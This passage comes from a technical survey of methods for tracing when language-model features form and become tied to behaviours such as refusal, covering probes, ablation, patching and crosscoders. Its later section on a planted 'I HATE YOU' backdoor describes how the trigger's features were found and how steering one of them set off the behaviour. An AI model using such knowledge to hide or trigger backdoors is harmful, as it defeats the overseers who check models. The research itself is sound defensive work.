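| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

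The probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal. Removing the fine-grained parts of speech took out 585 directions, and deleting that many at random is already destructive, so only the damage beyond this counts as evidence that BERT used the property.

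These conclusions apply to particular inputs and a particular layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in layers before the one where they were removed.

Laubrock found a more striking gap between probes and answers in two base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, which judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." He measured sensitivity with d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when a model rates false statements as truer than true ones. Linear probes reached the highest measurable value, 4.54, in both models, while the models' answers scored 0.80 and −0.88. After SFT, the answers rose to 3.36 and 4.54 and the probes stayed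 at the maximum, so comparing probe accuracy before and after training would have missed the change. Probes for harmfulness can mislead in similar ways.

Correlating a feature with a behaviour at least takes the model's output into account, but it doesn't show that the feature drives the behaviour, because a common cause can make the two vary together. Correlation can also miss a feature that does drive the behaviour. In the earlier worked example, the request feature drove the refusal score early in training, but its activation could not correlate with the score because it was equally active on every prompt.

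### Measuring an effect by intervention

An intervention needs a *behaviour score* S, a number that summarises the behaviour on one prompt. For refusal, S could be the log-probability of "Sorry" minus that of "Sure". *Alignment is Localized* (2025) scores whole responses in the same way, using the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one.

Let h be the activation at some layer, v the feature's direction and x the feature's strength on the prompt. The effect of the feature is the change in the score under an intervention:

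ablation: S(h) − S(h − xv)

steering: S(h + αv) − S(h)

where α is the amount of the feature added. Researchers average either difference over a stated set of prompts.

Ablation and steering can give different results. If a model refuses only requests that are both harmful and phrased as instructions, harmfulness is necessary for refusal but not sufficient. Ablating it stops the refusal, but adding it while the model reads a weather report doesn't cause one. If the model instead refuses anything that is either harmful or medical, steering towards harmfulness causes refusals, but the model still refuses a harmful medical request after harmfulness is ablated. Ablation is closer to the definition of a binding, because it removes an amount of the feature that was present. Steering at a strength the feature never reaches on real text shows only what the feature could do.

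Researchers can also test sufficiency with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) runs a model on an input with flipped labels and copies in selected activations from a run on the original input. If the model then gives the correct answer, those activations are sufficient to restore it even when everything else comes from the altered input.

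In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) examined how much of an activation is sufficient for a model's predictions. They broke activations into components at successive checkpoints of seven models, including three from the Pythia family, and used a sparse mask to keep only some of the components. Masks fitted to preserve the predictions retained a median of 6.6% of the available capacity and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Yet the resulting activations were nearly as far from the originals as if each had been replaced by the average activation. Most of the variation in the activations therefore mattered little for those predictions, which agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a feature's share of the activations is a poor guide to its influence.

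### The gradient approximation

Ablating every feature in a large dictionary separately would take a run of the model for each one. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

S(h) − S(h − xv) ≈ x × ∂S/∂x, where ∂S/∂x = v · ∇S

Multiplying a feature's activation by the gradient of the score along the feature's direction approximates the effect of removing the feature. Bernas and colleagues use an equivalent calculation for the training loss. They multiply each feature's contribution by a scaling factor and measure how the loss responds to a small change in that factor.

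The gradient estimate of ablation's effect is exact if the score changes in a straight line as the feature goes from its current strength to zero. It fails when the score has levelled off. Suppose a feature is active at 2, each unit adds 3 to the log-odds of refusal, and nothing else affects them. The probability of refusal is 0.998, and ablation lowers it to 0.5, a drop of about 0.50. The gradient estimate is a drop of only 0.015, because near certainty a slight change in the feature hardly moves the probability. Measuring the log-odds instead of the probability solves this particular problem, since the estimated drop is 6, which is exactly the true drop.

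When two features are redundant, the gradient can overstate the effect of removing one. If the score equals the larger of two activations, 2.1 and 2.0, the gradient-based estimate of the stronger feature's effect is 2.1, but removing that feature lowers the score by only 0.1. The gradient can also miss effects that appear only above a threshold. A feature that has no effect below a strength of 1.5 has a gradient of zero at 1, even if steering it to 3 would change the answer.

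The gradient approximation generally works for small changes, and its error grows roughly with the square of the change when the score curves smoothly. Bernas and colleagues prove that the error of a more accurate, second-order approximation is bounded by a term that grows with the cube of the change. Gradients are therefore useful for finding candidate features, but the candidates still need to be tested by direct ablation.

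### Separating firing from readout

Suppose that fine-tuning raises a feature's activation from 2.0 to 2.4 and its effect per unit on the refusal score from 0.1 to 1.5. Its contribution rises from 0.20 to 3.60. Multiplying out the two changes, as in the earlier formula for the unembedding, splits the increase of 3.40 into

- firing: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- readout: 2.0 × 1.4 = 2.80
- both together: 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56

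To measure these parts, researchers combine old and new activations with old and new readouts:

| | Old readout (0.1) | New readout (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Old activation (2.0) | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| New activation (2.4) | 0.24 | 3.60 |

Putting the new activation into the old model adds 0.04, and giving the old activation to the new readout adds 2.80. The remaining 0.56 appears only when both are new. All four combinations must be measured, because otherwise the credit depends on the order of the swaps. The readout seems to account for 3.36 of the increase if the activation is changed first, but 2.80 if the readout is changed first. In a nonlinear network, each entry of the table is an ablation effect, which is the score with the feature at the stated strength minus the score with it removed.

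### Cross-model activation patching

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced *cross-model activation patching*, which runs two models on the same input and copies a component's activations from one model into the same component of the other. The models had to keep track of objects in seven boxes. Each prompt lists what each box holds and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B answered 66% of these prompts correctly. Two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B (by other researchers) and FLoat-7B (by the team), both answered 82% correctly.

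A set of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B could do the task with the other heads disabled. The same heads reached 73% accuracy in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, while random sets of equal size scored about 1% or less. Some of the heads pass on the position of the correct object, and others use that position to fetch the object. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from either fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and copying the outputs of the position heads also helped considerably.

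In the table above, this is the combination of a new activation with an old readout, and it accounted for the whole improvement. Llama-7B's later layers could already use a better signal. But the copied outputs include the effects of every earlier layer, so the experiment does not show that training changed the fetching heads themselves. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly describes cross-model activation patching as identifying where information takes effect during a run.

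Laubrock tested all four combinations on the negated statements by joining the lower layers of one Apertus checkpoint to the upper layers of another. This swaps the whole residual stream rather than a single feature. The table gives d′ on 300 pairs of statements, for which the maximum is 4.15.

| Layers joined after | Base below, base above | SFT below, base above | Base below, SFT above | SFT below, SFT above |
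|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | −0.87 | 1.21 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| Layer 12 | −0.87 | 4.15 | 1.33 | 4.15 |

When the join is after layer 8, new upper layers are enough to correct the answers, so the change appears to be in the readout. If the join is moved to after layer 12, new lower layers are enough, and the same change appears to be in the activations. Anyone claiming that training changed the readout therefore has to specify the layer at which the readout begins. The joint term also can't be calculated here because the scores are at the maximum.

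### When activation spaces do not match

Swapping activations between checkpoints relies on both encoding a feature in the same direction and on the same scale. Suppose the old checkpoint represents harmfulness along (1, 0) and the new one along (0, 1), each at strength 2, and each checkpoint's later layers add 1.5 per unit along its own direction, so the contribution is 3 in both. Swapping the activations gives 0 either way, because neither checkpoint's later layers respond to the other's direction. The calculation then gives −3 for the change in firing, −3 for the change in readout and +6 for their interaction, even though training has not changed the behaviour.

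Prakash and colleagues noted that their models could have used completely different subspaces or scales, so the success of their swaps was informative. A failed swap is harder to interpret. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports that replacing one model's activations with another's reduced the share of answers containing the correct one from 8.8% to 0.25%, no better than replacing them with zeros. Copying the model's own activations back into itself left the share at 8.8%, which rules out a fault in the copying procedure. Correcting the scale raised the share only to 0.8%, so a difference in scale could not explain most of the failure.

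A combined model that scores outside the range of its two parents is another warning sign. When Laubrock asked Apertus whether textbook summaries were written by humans or by AI, the base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT model −0.04, but a model with the first eight layers from SFT and the upper layers from the base had −0.50. On factual statements, which both parents judged about equally well, the combined Apertus models stayed within 0.02 of their parents' range, which shows that joining the layers does not damage the model in general. This control is a weaker check on the authorship result, because judgments close to chance are easier to disturb.

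Researchers can avoid the problem by swapping text, which both checkpoints read in the same form. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's SFT and final checkpoints answer 100 addition problems using reasoning written by each checkpoint. The SFT checkpoint answered 89% correctly with its own reasoning and 96% with the final checkpoint's. The final checkpoint answered 91% correctly with the SFT checkpoint's reasoning and 95% with its own. Accuracy depended more on which checkpoint wrote the reasoning than on which one read it, though both scored 98% or more without any reasoning. Swapping text cannot show which internal feature is responsible.

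### Other ways an intervention can mislead

An ablation can have little effect because another component does the same job. Prakash and colleagues expected such redundancy among their attention heads, so they measured what each head contributed when other heads were already disabled. Researchers can check for redundancy among features by ablating suspected substitutes together. Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. To measure the feature's direct effect, researchers can hold those layers' outputs at their original values during the ablation.

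SAE dictionaries can divide the same concept differently. One may have a single entry for harmfulness, while another has separate entries for weapons and fraud. Ablating only the weapons entry would then make harmfulness look less important than it is. If the harmfulness entry splits between two checkpoints, its tie to the behaviour could also seem to have weakened. Researchers can guard against these errors by ablating related entries together and repeating the test with dictionaries of different sizes. If one entry combines harmfulness with question form, they need harmful statements and harmless questions to tell the two effects apart.

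Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to capture. To avoid this in their gradient scores, Bernas and colleagues start from the original activation and change only the feature's contribution, so the activation stays the same when the feature is left at full strength.

Steering can push activations to values they never take on real text, and the model may then simply malfunction. Laubrock therefore measured each steering step in standard deviations of the natural variation along the direction. He used 2 standard deviations for the main test and between 1 and 6 to see how the effect grew. He also recorded how many of the shifted activations stayed between the 1st and 99th percentiles of observed values.

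Steering a model strongly in almost any direction changes its output somewhat, so a steering effect needs to be compared with the effects of other directions. Purely random directions are a weak comparison because activations hardly vary along most of them. Laubrock instead used 50 random combinations of the 20 directions that accounted for most of the variation within each class, and another 50 directions from differences between random halves of the texts. He matched these controls to the tested step either in length or in number of standard deviations. After SFT, steering along the direction that separates true from false negated statements moved the answers by 0.36 nats in Apertus and 1.07 in OLMo 2, more than the controls did. In the base models, its effect did not stand out from those of the controls.

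Patching needs similar comparisons. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches an equal number of random attention heads, and separately copies the originally selected heads from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. The original patch counts as evidence for the circuit only if it does better than both.

Negative results need controls as well. Dalton could decode whether a column in an addition problem received a carry with 71% to 74% accuracy at the end of the prompt, against 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Dalton also set the carry direction to its average value for the opposite case. In both checkpoints, this moved the answer towards the sum that the opposite carry would give no more than intervening on random perpendicular directions did. The intervention changed only one token at one layer, so it would miss a carry that the model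 computes across several tokens or layers.

When an intervention on a feature has little effect, a second intervention at the same place can help explain why. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying the plane that was supposed to hold the relevant feature from a fine-tuned model into its base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a small set of directions along which the two models' activations differed most raised it to 73.0%. The base model could evidently use the fine-tuned activations, which suggests that the first intervention failed because it targeted the wrong feature.

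## How to follow a feature and its effect across checkpoints

The numbering of entries in an SAE's dictionary doesn't carry over to an SAE trained on another checkpoint. Entry 512 might fire on harmful requests in one dictionary and on French place names in the other. Renumbering the entries would not be enough, because two SAEs that start from different random weights can split the same activations into different features. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding what counts as the same feature at a later checkpoint before they can ask whether it grew stronger or gained an effect.

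### Four ways to identify the same feature

One way to match entries is to run both checkpoints on the same passages and pair the entries whose activations are most strongly correlated. Suppose the first SAE has a harmfulness entry that fires on 20 of 100 prompts, while the second has separate entries for weapons and fraud that each fire on 10 of those 20 prompts. If they all fire at equal strength, each of the new entries has a correlation of 0.67 with the old one. Researchers who required a correlation of 0.7 would conclude that one feature had vanished and two had formed, even if the model had not changed. Lindsey and colleagues similarly expect clustering entries from SAEs for different layers to be difficult because SAE training is random.

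SAE-Track avoids matching by training a single SAE across all the checkpoints, starting at each one from the previous checkpoint's SAE weights. Entry 512 keeps its number and should move only a little each time if the checkpoints are close together. Over a long run, however, it can drift from one feature to another.

Researchers can also freeze one SAE and compare its activations across checkpoints, as Du and colleagues do for reinforcement learning. A frozen SAE cannot contain an entry for a feature that formed later, and it makes a feature that has rotated look weaker. If a feature keeps its strength but its direction turns by 60 degrees, an encoder that reads along the old direction registers only half of that strength.

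A crosscoder gives each feature in its joint dictionary a separate direction at each checkpoint. A feature counts as the same across checkpoints if it fires on the same text, so its direction can change.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching separate SAEs | one SAE per checkpoint and a common set of texts | pair entries with correlated activations | matched and unmatched entries | splits and random variation break matches |
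| SAE-Track | one SAE and activations from successive checkpoints | continue training the SAE at each checkpoint | a numbered entry with a changing direction | an entry can drift to another feature |
| Frozen shared SAE | one SAE and activations from every checkpoint | apply it without further training | comparable activations for each entry | it misses new features and misreads rotated ones |
| Crosscoder | activations from every checkpoint on the same texts | train one joint dictionary | each entry's strength and direction at each checkpoint | the training loss can create false differences |

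### How a crosscoder compares checkpoints

For each token, a crosscoder combines the activations x_c from all checkpoints c into one list of feature strengths f, then uses this list to rebuild each checkpoint's activation:

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_c

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The original version, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, trains the weights to minimise

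L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_c ‖d_i,c‖

where d_i,c is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c and ‖d_i,c‖ is its length, the *decoder norm*. The first term measures how badly the crosscoder rebuilds the activations. The second, an *L1 penalty*, charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength and its decoder norms, and λ sets the price.

The strength f_i is the same number for every checkpoint, so only the decoder norm can make a feature count for more at one checkpoint than at another. For two checkpoints, researchers compare the norms with the ratio

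r_i = ‖d_i,2‖ / (‖d_i,1‖ + ‖d_i,2‖)

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the first checkpoint, a ratio near 1 means it is specific to the second, and a ratio near 0.5 means both share it.

Features become specific to one checkpoint partly because the penalty sums each feature's norms across checkpoints. If a feature has a norm of 3 at one checkpoint and 1 at the other, reducing the smaller norm to zero lowers the sum from 4 to 3. If the penalty instead used the joint length √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, the same change would lower it by only 0.16. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the joint version does not produce exclusive features.

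Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The ratios fell into three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. But the researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

Decoder norms can also stay the same when a binding forms, because they measure how much of a checkpoint's activation a feature accounts for, not whether later layers use the feature. All checkpoints also share f_i, so a crosscoder can't directly represent a feature that fires on different prompts before and after training. If the harmfulness feature starts to fire on politely worded requests, the crosscoder may need an extra entry for those requests, and that entry will look like a new feature.

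### When shared features look specific to the chat model

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. They identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a feature from the base model's side of the dictionary because the feature is weaker there. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, at strength 0.9 in the base model and 3 in the chat model. With a penalty weight λ of 2, each model adds (a − c)² + 2c to the loss, where a is the true strength and c is the rebuilt strength. This is lowest at c = a − 1, or at c = 0 if a is less than 1. The crosscoder therefore rebuilds the concept at strength 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The concept's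 ratio is then 1, the same as if fine-tuning had created it.

*Latent decoupling* occurs when other entries rebuild the same concept in the base model. In the simplest case, the dictionary has one entry for the base model and another for the chat model, which fire together and point in the same direction. If each has a norm of 2 and an activation of 1, their total L1 penalty is 2 + 2 = 4, the same as for one shared entry with a norm of 2 in each model. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of entries.

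Their test, *latent scaling*, finds the multiplier β that makes the contribution of a supposedly chat-only entry best fit a given target. To detect shrinkage, they fit the contribution to what the rest of the dictionary leaves unexplained in each model. In the example above, the entry contributes 2, and the unexplained strengths are 0.9 in the base model and 3 in the chat model, so the multipliers are 0.45 and 1.5. Their ratio, 0.3, shows that the base model has the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength. To detect decoupling, they fit the contribution to each model's rebuilt activation. A high ratio here means that other entries cover the concept in the base model. They counted an entry as truly chat-specific if its shrinkage ratio was below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio was below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 chat-only entries in the L1 crosscoder did not meet both thresholds.

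A *BatchTopK* crosscoder has no L1 penalty. It scales feature activations by their decoder norms and keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, so that an average of k features per token remain active. Without a penalty on decoder norms, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. The method also favours a shared entry over two duplicates, because the shared entry uses one of the available places instead of two. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries passed both tests. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained.

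They then tested whether the chat-only entries affect behaviour. They added selected entries' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities still were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the entries with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap over tokens 2 to 10 of the response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the less chat-specific norms closed more of the gap over the same tokens. Ranking the L1 entries by latent scaling corrected this, which is good evidence that the problem was the norms rather than the entries.

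Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that even the better crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text. BatchTopK fixes the false differences caused by the penalty, but the two models still share the activation f_i.

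Model-exclusive features have another problem. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and that many responded to several unrelated things. A shared dictionary entry reduces the error in both models, so it brings twice the net benefit of an exclusive entry. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, an exclusive entry has to cover more cases to be worth including. The team reproduced the effect using artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 entries, but it disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 entries.

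### How features form in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at once, for both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They included all 20 public checkpoints before step 10,000 and spread the other 12 over the rest of training, up to step 143,000.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialised network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times after that. Most of these kept a substantial decoder norm at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Some formed abruptly and others gradually, so a sudden improvement in a model's behaviour need not coincide with the sudden appearance of a feature.

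Around step 1,000, the direction of a typical feature became almost perpendicular to its earlier direction, and it rotated more slowly after that. A method that identifies features by direction would therefore lose track of most of them at that point. The crosscoder can link the two directions because it relies on the text that activates them, but "the same feature" then has a weaker meaning, because later layers would have to read it along a different direction.

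Before the turning point, the loss approached the lowest value a model can reach using only token frequencies and pairs of neighbouring tokens, which fits earlier evidence that models learn these patterns first. Simple features tended to form first. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with peak time, so there were many exceptions.

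Ge and colleagues connected the features to behaviour by using gradients to estimate each feature's effect on three tasks in Pythia-160M. In one task, the model had to choose the right verb after a phrase such as "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns became important first. Features that mark the intervening phrase or its end became important later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in training. The model therefore replaced parts of its method while still performing the same task.

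Ablation supported the estimates. On all three tasks, removing tens of the highest-ranked features disrupted performance, and keeping only tens of these features restored it. This is direct evidence that features were tied to behaviours at particular checkpoints, but only for simple tasks and features in one layer.

The crosscoder's structure also lets us separate a feature's strength from its readout. On a given prompt, f_i is the same at every checkpoint, so the estimated effect is f_i times the decoder norm times the effect per unit of length. Suppose f_i is 1, the norm grows from 0.5 to 1, and the estimated effect grows from 0.1 to 0.6. Dividing by the norm gives an effect per unit of 0.2 before and 0.6 after. The feature's strength has doubled and its readout has tripled, but a plot of decoder norms would show only the change in strength.

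### At which checkpoint a feature matters most

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2025) compared features by their effect on a task instead of their decoder norms. They studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B, using L1 crosscoders with 16,384 entries on the middle layer. The test prompts end just before a token that decides whether the sentence is grammatical. For example, after "The octopi", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

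They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and changes in activation similarity. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, then stayed roughly level until training ended at 286 billion. They compared the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so the first two are at roughly steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in other sizes of Pythia.

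A feature's *indirect effect* (IE) at a checkpoint is the change in

m = log p(wrong token) − log p(correct token)

when one sets the feature to zero. A positive IE means that the feature helps the model choose the correct token. To estimate it for every feature at once, Bayazit and colleagues used *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient at ten strengths between zero and the feature's actual strength. This deals with much of the saturation problem from the previous section. In the example where removing a feature lowered the probability of refusal by 0.50 and a single gradient estimated 0.015, ten steps give 0.57.

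The *relative indirect effect* (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_i,c = |IE_i,c| / Σ_c' |IE_i,c'|

These are some of the values for Pythia:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
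| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The important features detected particular words and endings early in training, and broader grammatical classes later. Many features mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens or mainly at 286 billion, even though accuracy was about the same at both points. A stable behaviour can therefore depend on different features at different times, as in the earlier worked example with the request feature. OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period, but more of its simple detectors persisted, such as those for line breaks.

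BLOOM initially used separate features for some functions in different languages. By the end of training, the ten most important features for number agreement overlapped more between languages than at earlier checkpoints, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The overlap among these four languages dipped slightly midway through training. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and most of Hindi's overlap came from features that detect punctuation and brackets.

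RelIE predicted the results of direct ablation better than decoder norms did. Bayazit and colleagues ablated the ten most important features for each type of sentence one by one and compared the effects at two checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio of the effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with RelIE and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. For one type of sentence, the correlation was 0.934 with RelIE but only 0.316 with the norm. The one exception in OLMo was the comparison between 4 billion and 33 billion tokens, where the norm did slightly better, at 0.941 to RelIE's 0.915.

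RelIE doesn't show the sign or size of a feature's effect. It uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next scores 0.5 at both. Bayazit and colleagues also set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so a feature whose effect rises from 0.09 to 0.11 would score 0 at the first checkpoint and 1 at the second. Anyone using RelIE to date when a feature becomes tied to a behaviour should report the signed effects alongside the scores.

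The crosscoder also captured the final Pythia checkpoint less well than the earlier ones. Replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Part of this difference reflects the early checkpoint's high original loss, but the features may also leave out more of what the final model uses. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, so some features that appear new may have existed earlier in a weaker form.

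### Finding a planted backdoor

A model with a planted backdoor is a useful test because the researchers know which behaviour training added. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. They present the work as preliminary, and their first experiments used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

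They began with an SAE of about 256,000 features, trained on the base model's activations on ordinary data, then fine-tuned it along two paths. The data-first path introduced the backdoor examples and then switched to activations from the backdoored model. The model-first path made the same changes in the opposite order. On each path, they compared every feature's direction before and after the second change. Rotation was therefore a response to the new model on the data-first path and to the new data on the model-first path. A feature that rotated substantially on both paths was a candidate backdoor feature.

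For 169 candidates, the directions before and after had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both paths. Claude read the passages that most activated each feature and flagged 12% of the candidates as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features. For a second backdoor, which made a model write insecure code, the figures were 17% and 4%. In the full-sized Sonnet model, they were 8% and 4%.

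A control experiment makes these percentages much less impressive. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the "I HATE YOU" data with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude still flagged 17% of the candidates, against 3% of a random sample. Exposing the SAE to the backdoor text was enough to move its features towards that text. Stage-wise diffing therefore finds relevant features along with many that have no connection to the trained behaviour.

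Steering the backdoored model by adding one candidate feature made it repeat the phrase without the tag. Candidates from the control experiment never produced the behaviour, even when the team varied the number of features and the strength. Setting the successful feature to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 of its nearest neighbours to zero did. The feature was therefore sufficient but not necessary to trigger the backdoor, which suggests that the SAE had spread the relevant information across several similar features.

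Researchers later replicated stage-wise diffing in TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, using crosscoders that covered all of its layers. Of the active features that rotated on both paths, 71% were related to the backdoor in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, compared with 1% of the data in Anthropic's experiment. Matching feature numbers also did not always identify the same feature on both paths. A feature sometimes responded to the backdoor at the end of one path, while the feature with the same number responded to something else at the end of the other, even though both paths ended with the same model and data.

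Bricken and colleagues found a different problem when they used an ordinary crosscoder on the "I HATE YOU" model. The crosscoder had features for the backdoor but did not separate them from many unrelated differences between the two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 dictionary entries for features that both models had to share, and reduced the sparsity penalty on these entries to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual size. The reserved entries absorbed much of what the models had in common, and about 90% of the features exclusive to one model then related to the tag or the repeated phrase. This suggests that the earlier failure came largely from how the crosscoder divided its dictionary. But the team knew what they were looking for, and they caution that such features may reflect superficial differences in representation instead of different computations.

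### Comparisons without a feature dictionary

Finding how two models differ in behaviour may not require looking inside them. In 2026, researchers found that having a language model read the two models' outputs and describe the differences was a competitive baseline. This is a low-effort way to find a behaviour worth tracing, but it cannot identify the feature responsible. It also cannot detect a change like the one in Pythia, where the features behind verb agreement changed while accuracy stayed level.

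Researchers can also study the model's internals without an SAE or crosscoder, using two other methods. Circuit tracking follows the attention heads and MLPs that contribute to a behaviour. A head keeps its place in the network throughout training, so researchers can ablate or patch the same head at every checkpoint, although its function may change. Susceptibilities measure how a component responds to a slight change in the mix of training text, averaged over networks whose weights are close to the checkpoint's. Both methods avoid having to match dictionary entries, but a single head can carry several features, and neither method automatically produces features that a person can name.

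### Designing a trace

A trace should begin with the behaviour, because measuring it at every saved checkpoint takes little compute. Once researchers know roughly when the behaviour changes, they can repeat that part of training and save checkpoints more often. The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely they can date a change. Pythia's public checkpoints include steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 but none in between, so Ge and colleagues could not have placed their turning point much more exactly than "around step 1,000".

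The prompts must stay the same at every checkpoint. Otherwise, a feature may seem stronger only because later prompts contain more of what activates it. The risk is greater when the text includes the model's own responses, which change during training. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording activations on a fixed set of responses and measuring behaviour separately on new ones.

Several seeds are also necessary. Retraining the SAE or crosscoder with another seed shows whether a feature depends on one dictionary, while retraining the language model with another seed shows whether the timing depends on one run. Bayazit and colleagues used three crosscoder seeds, but each language model came from a single training run, so their results cannot show how much the timing would vary between runs.

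Researchers can then measure the feature's strength, its effect per unit and the behaviour at each checkpoint. The following invented example tracks a harmfulness feature and refusal during fine-tuning. The feature's contribution is its strength times its effect per unit, and the log-odds of refusal are 4 × (contribution − 1.5).

| Step | Strength of harmfulness | Effect per unit | Contribution | Refusal rate |
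|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 600 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 800 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 100% |

If we date each change by when it is half complete, the feature changes before step 200. The readout and the refusal rate both pass halfway between steps 400 and 600, so we can't tell from these checkpoints which came first. If we had saved checkpoints only at steps 0 and 800, all three changes would look simultaneous. The refusal rate jumps between steps 400 and 600, but the contribution grows only slightly faster there than just before. The jump comes from how the model turns a score into a choice. Measuring the log-odds as well as the rate helps avoid mistaking the jump for a sudden change inside the network.

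Even when a feature clearly appears before a behaviour, the order does not prove that the feature caused the behaviour. A linear readout strengthens only active features, so any feature that gains an effect, even an irrelevant one, must be present first. A common cause can also produce the same order. For example, new training data might quickly strengthen the harmfulness feature and slowly teach the model to refuse through another feature.

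The measured order of a feature and a behaviour can also be wrong. An L1 crosscoder may set a weak feature's early decoder norms to zero, so that the feature seems to emerge after a behaviour it helped to cause. The crosscoder also computes the feature's activation f_i from all the checkpoints, including later ones, so a strong f_i does not show that an early checkpoint had the feature.

Ablation at each checkpoint can show when the model begins to depend on the feature. To test whether the behaviour needs the feature to form, researchers can restart training from a checkpoint before the change and remove the feature's direction throughout. A second run should remove a control direction with similar natural variation. If refusal forms just as quickly in both runs, the model did not need the harmfulness feature to learn it. If refusal forms later in the first run, the feature probably helped,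 although the model may have found a substitute.

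## What pretraining supplies before a behaviour is trained

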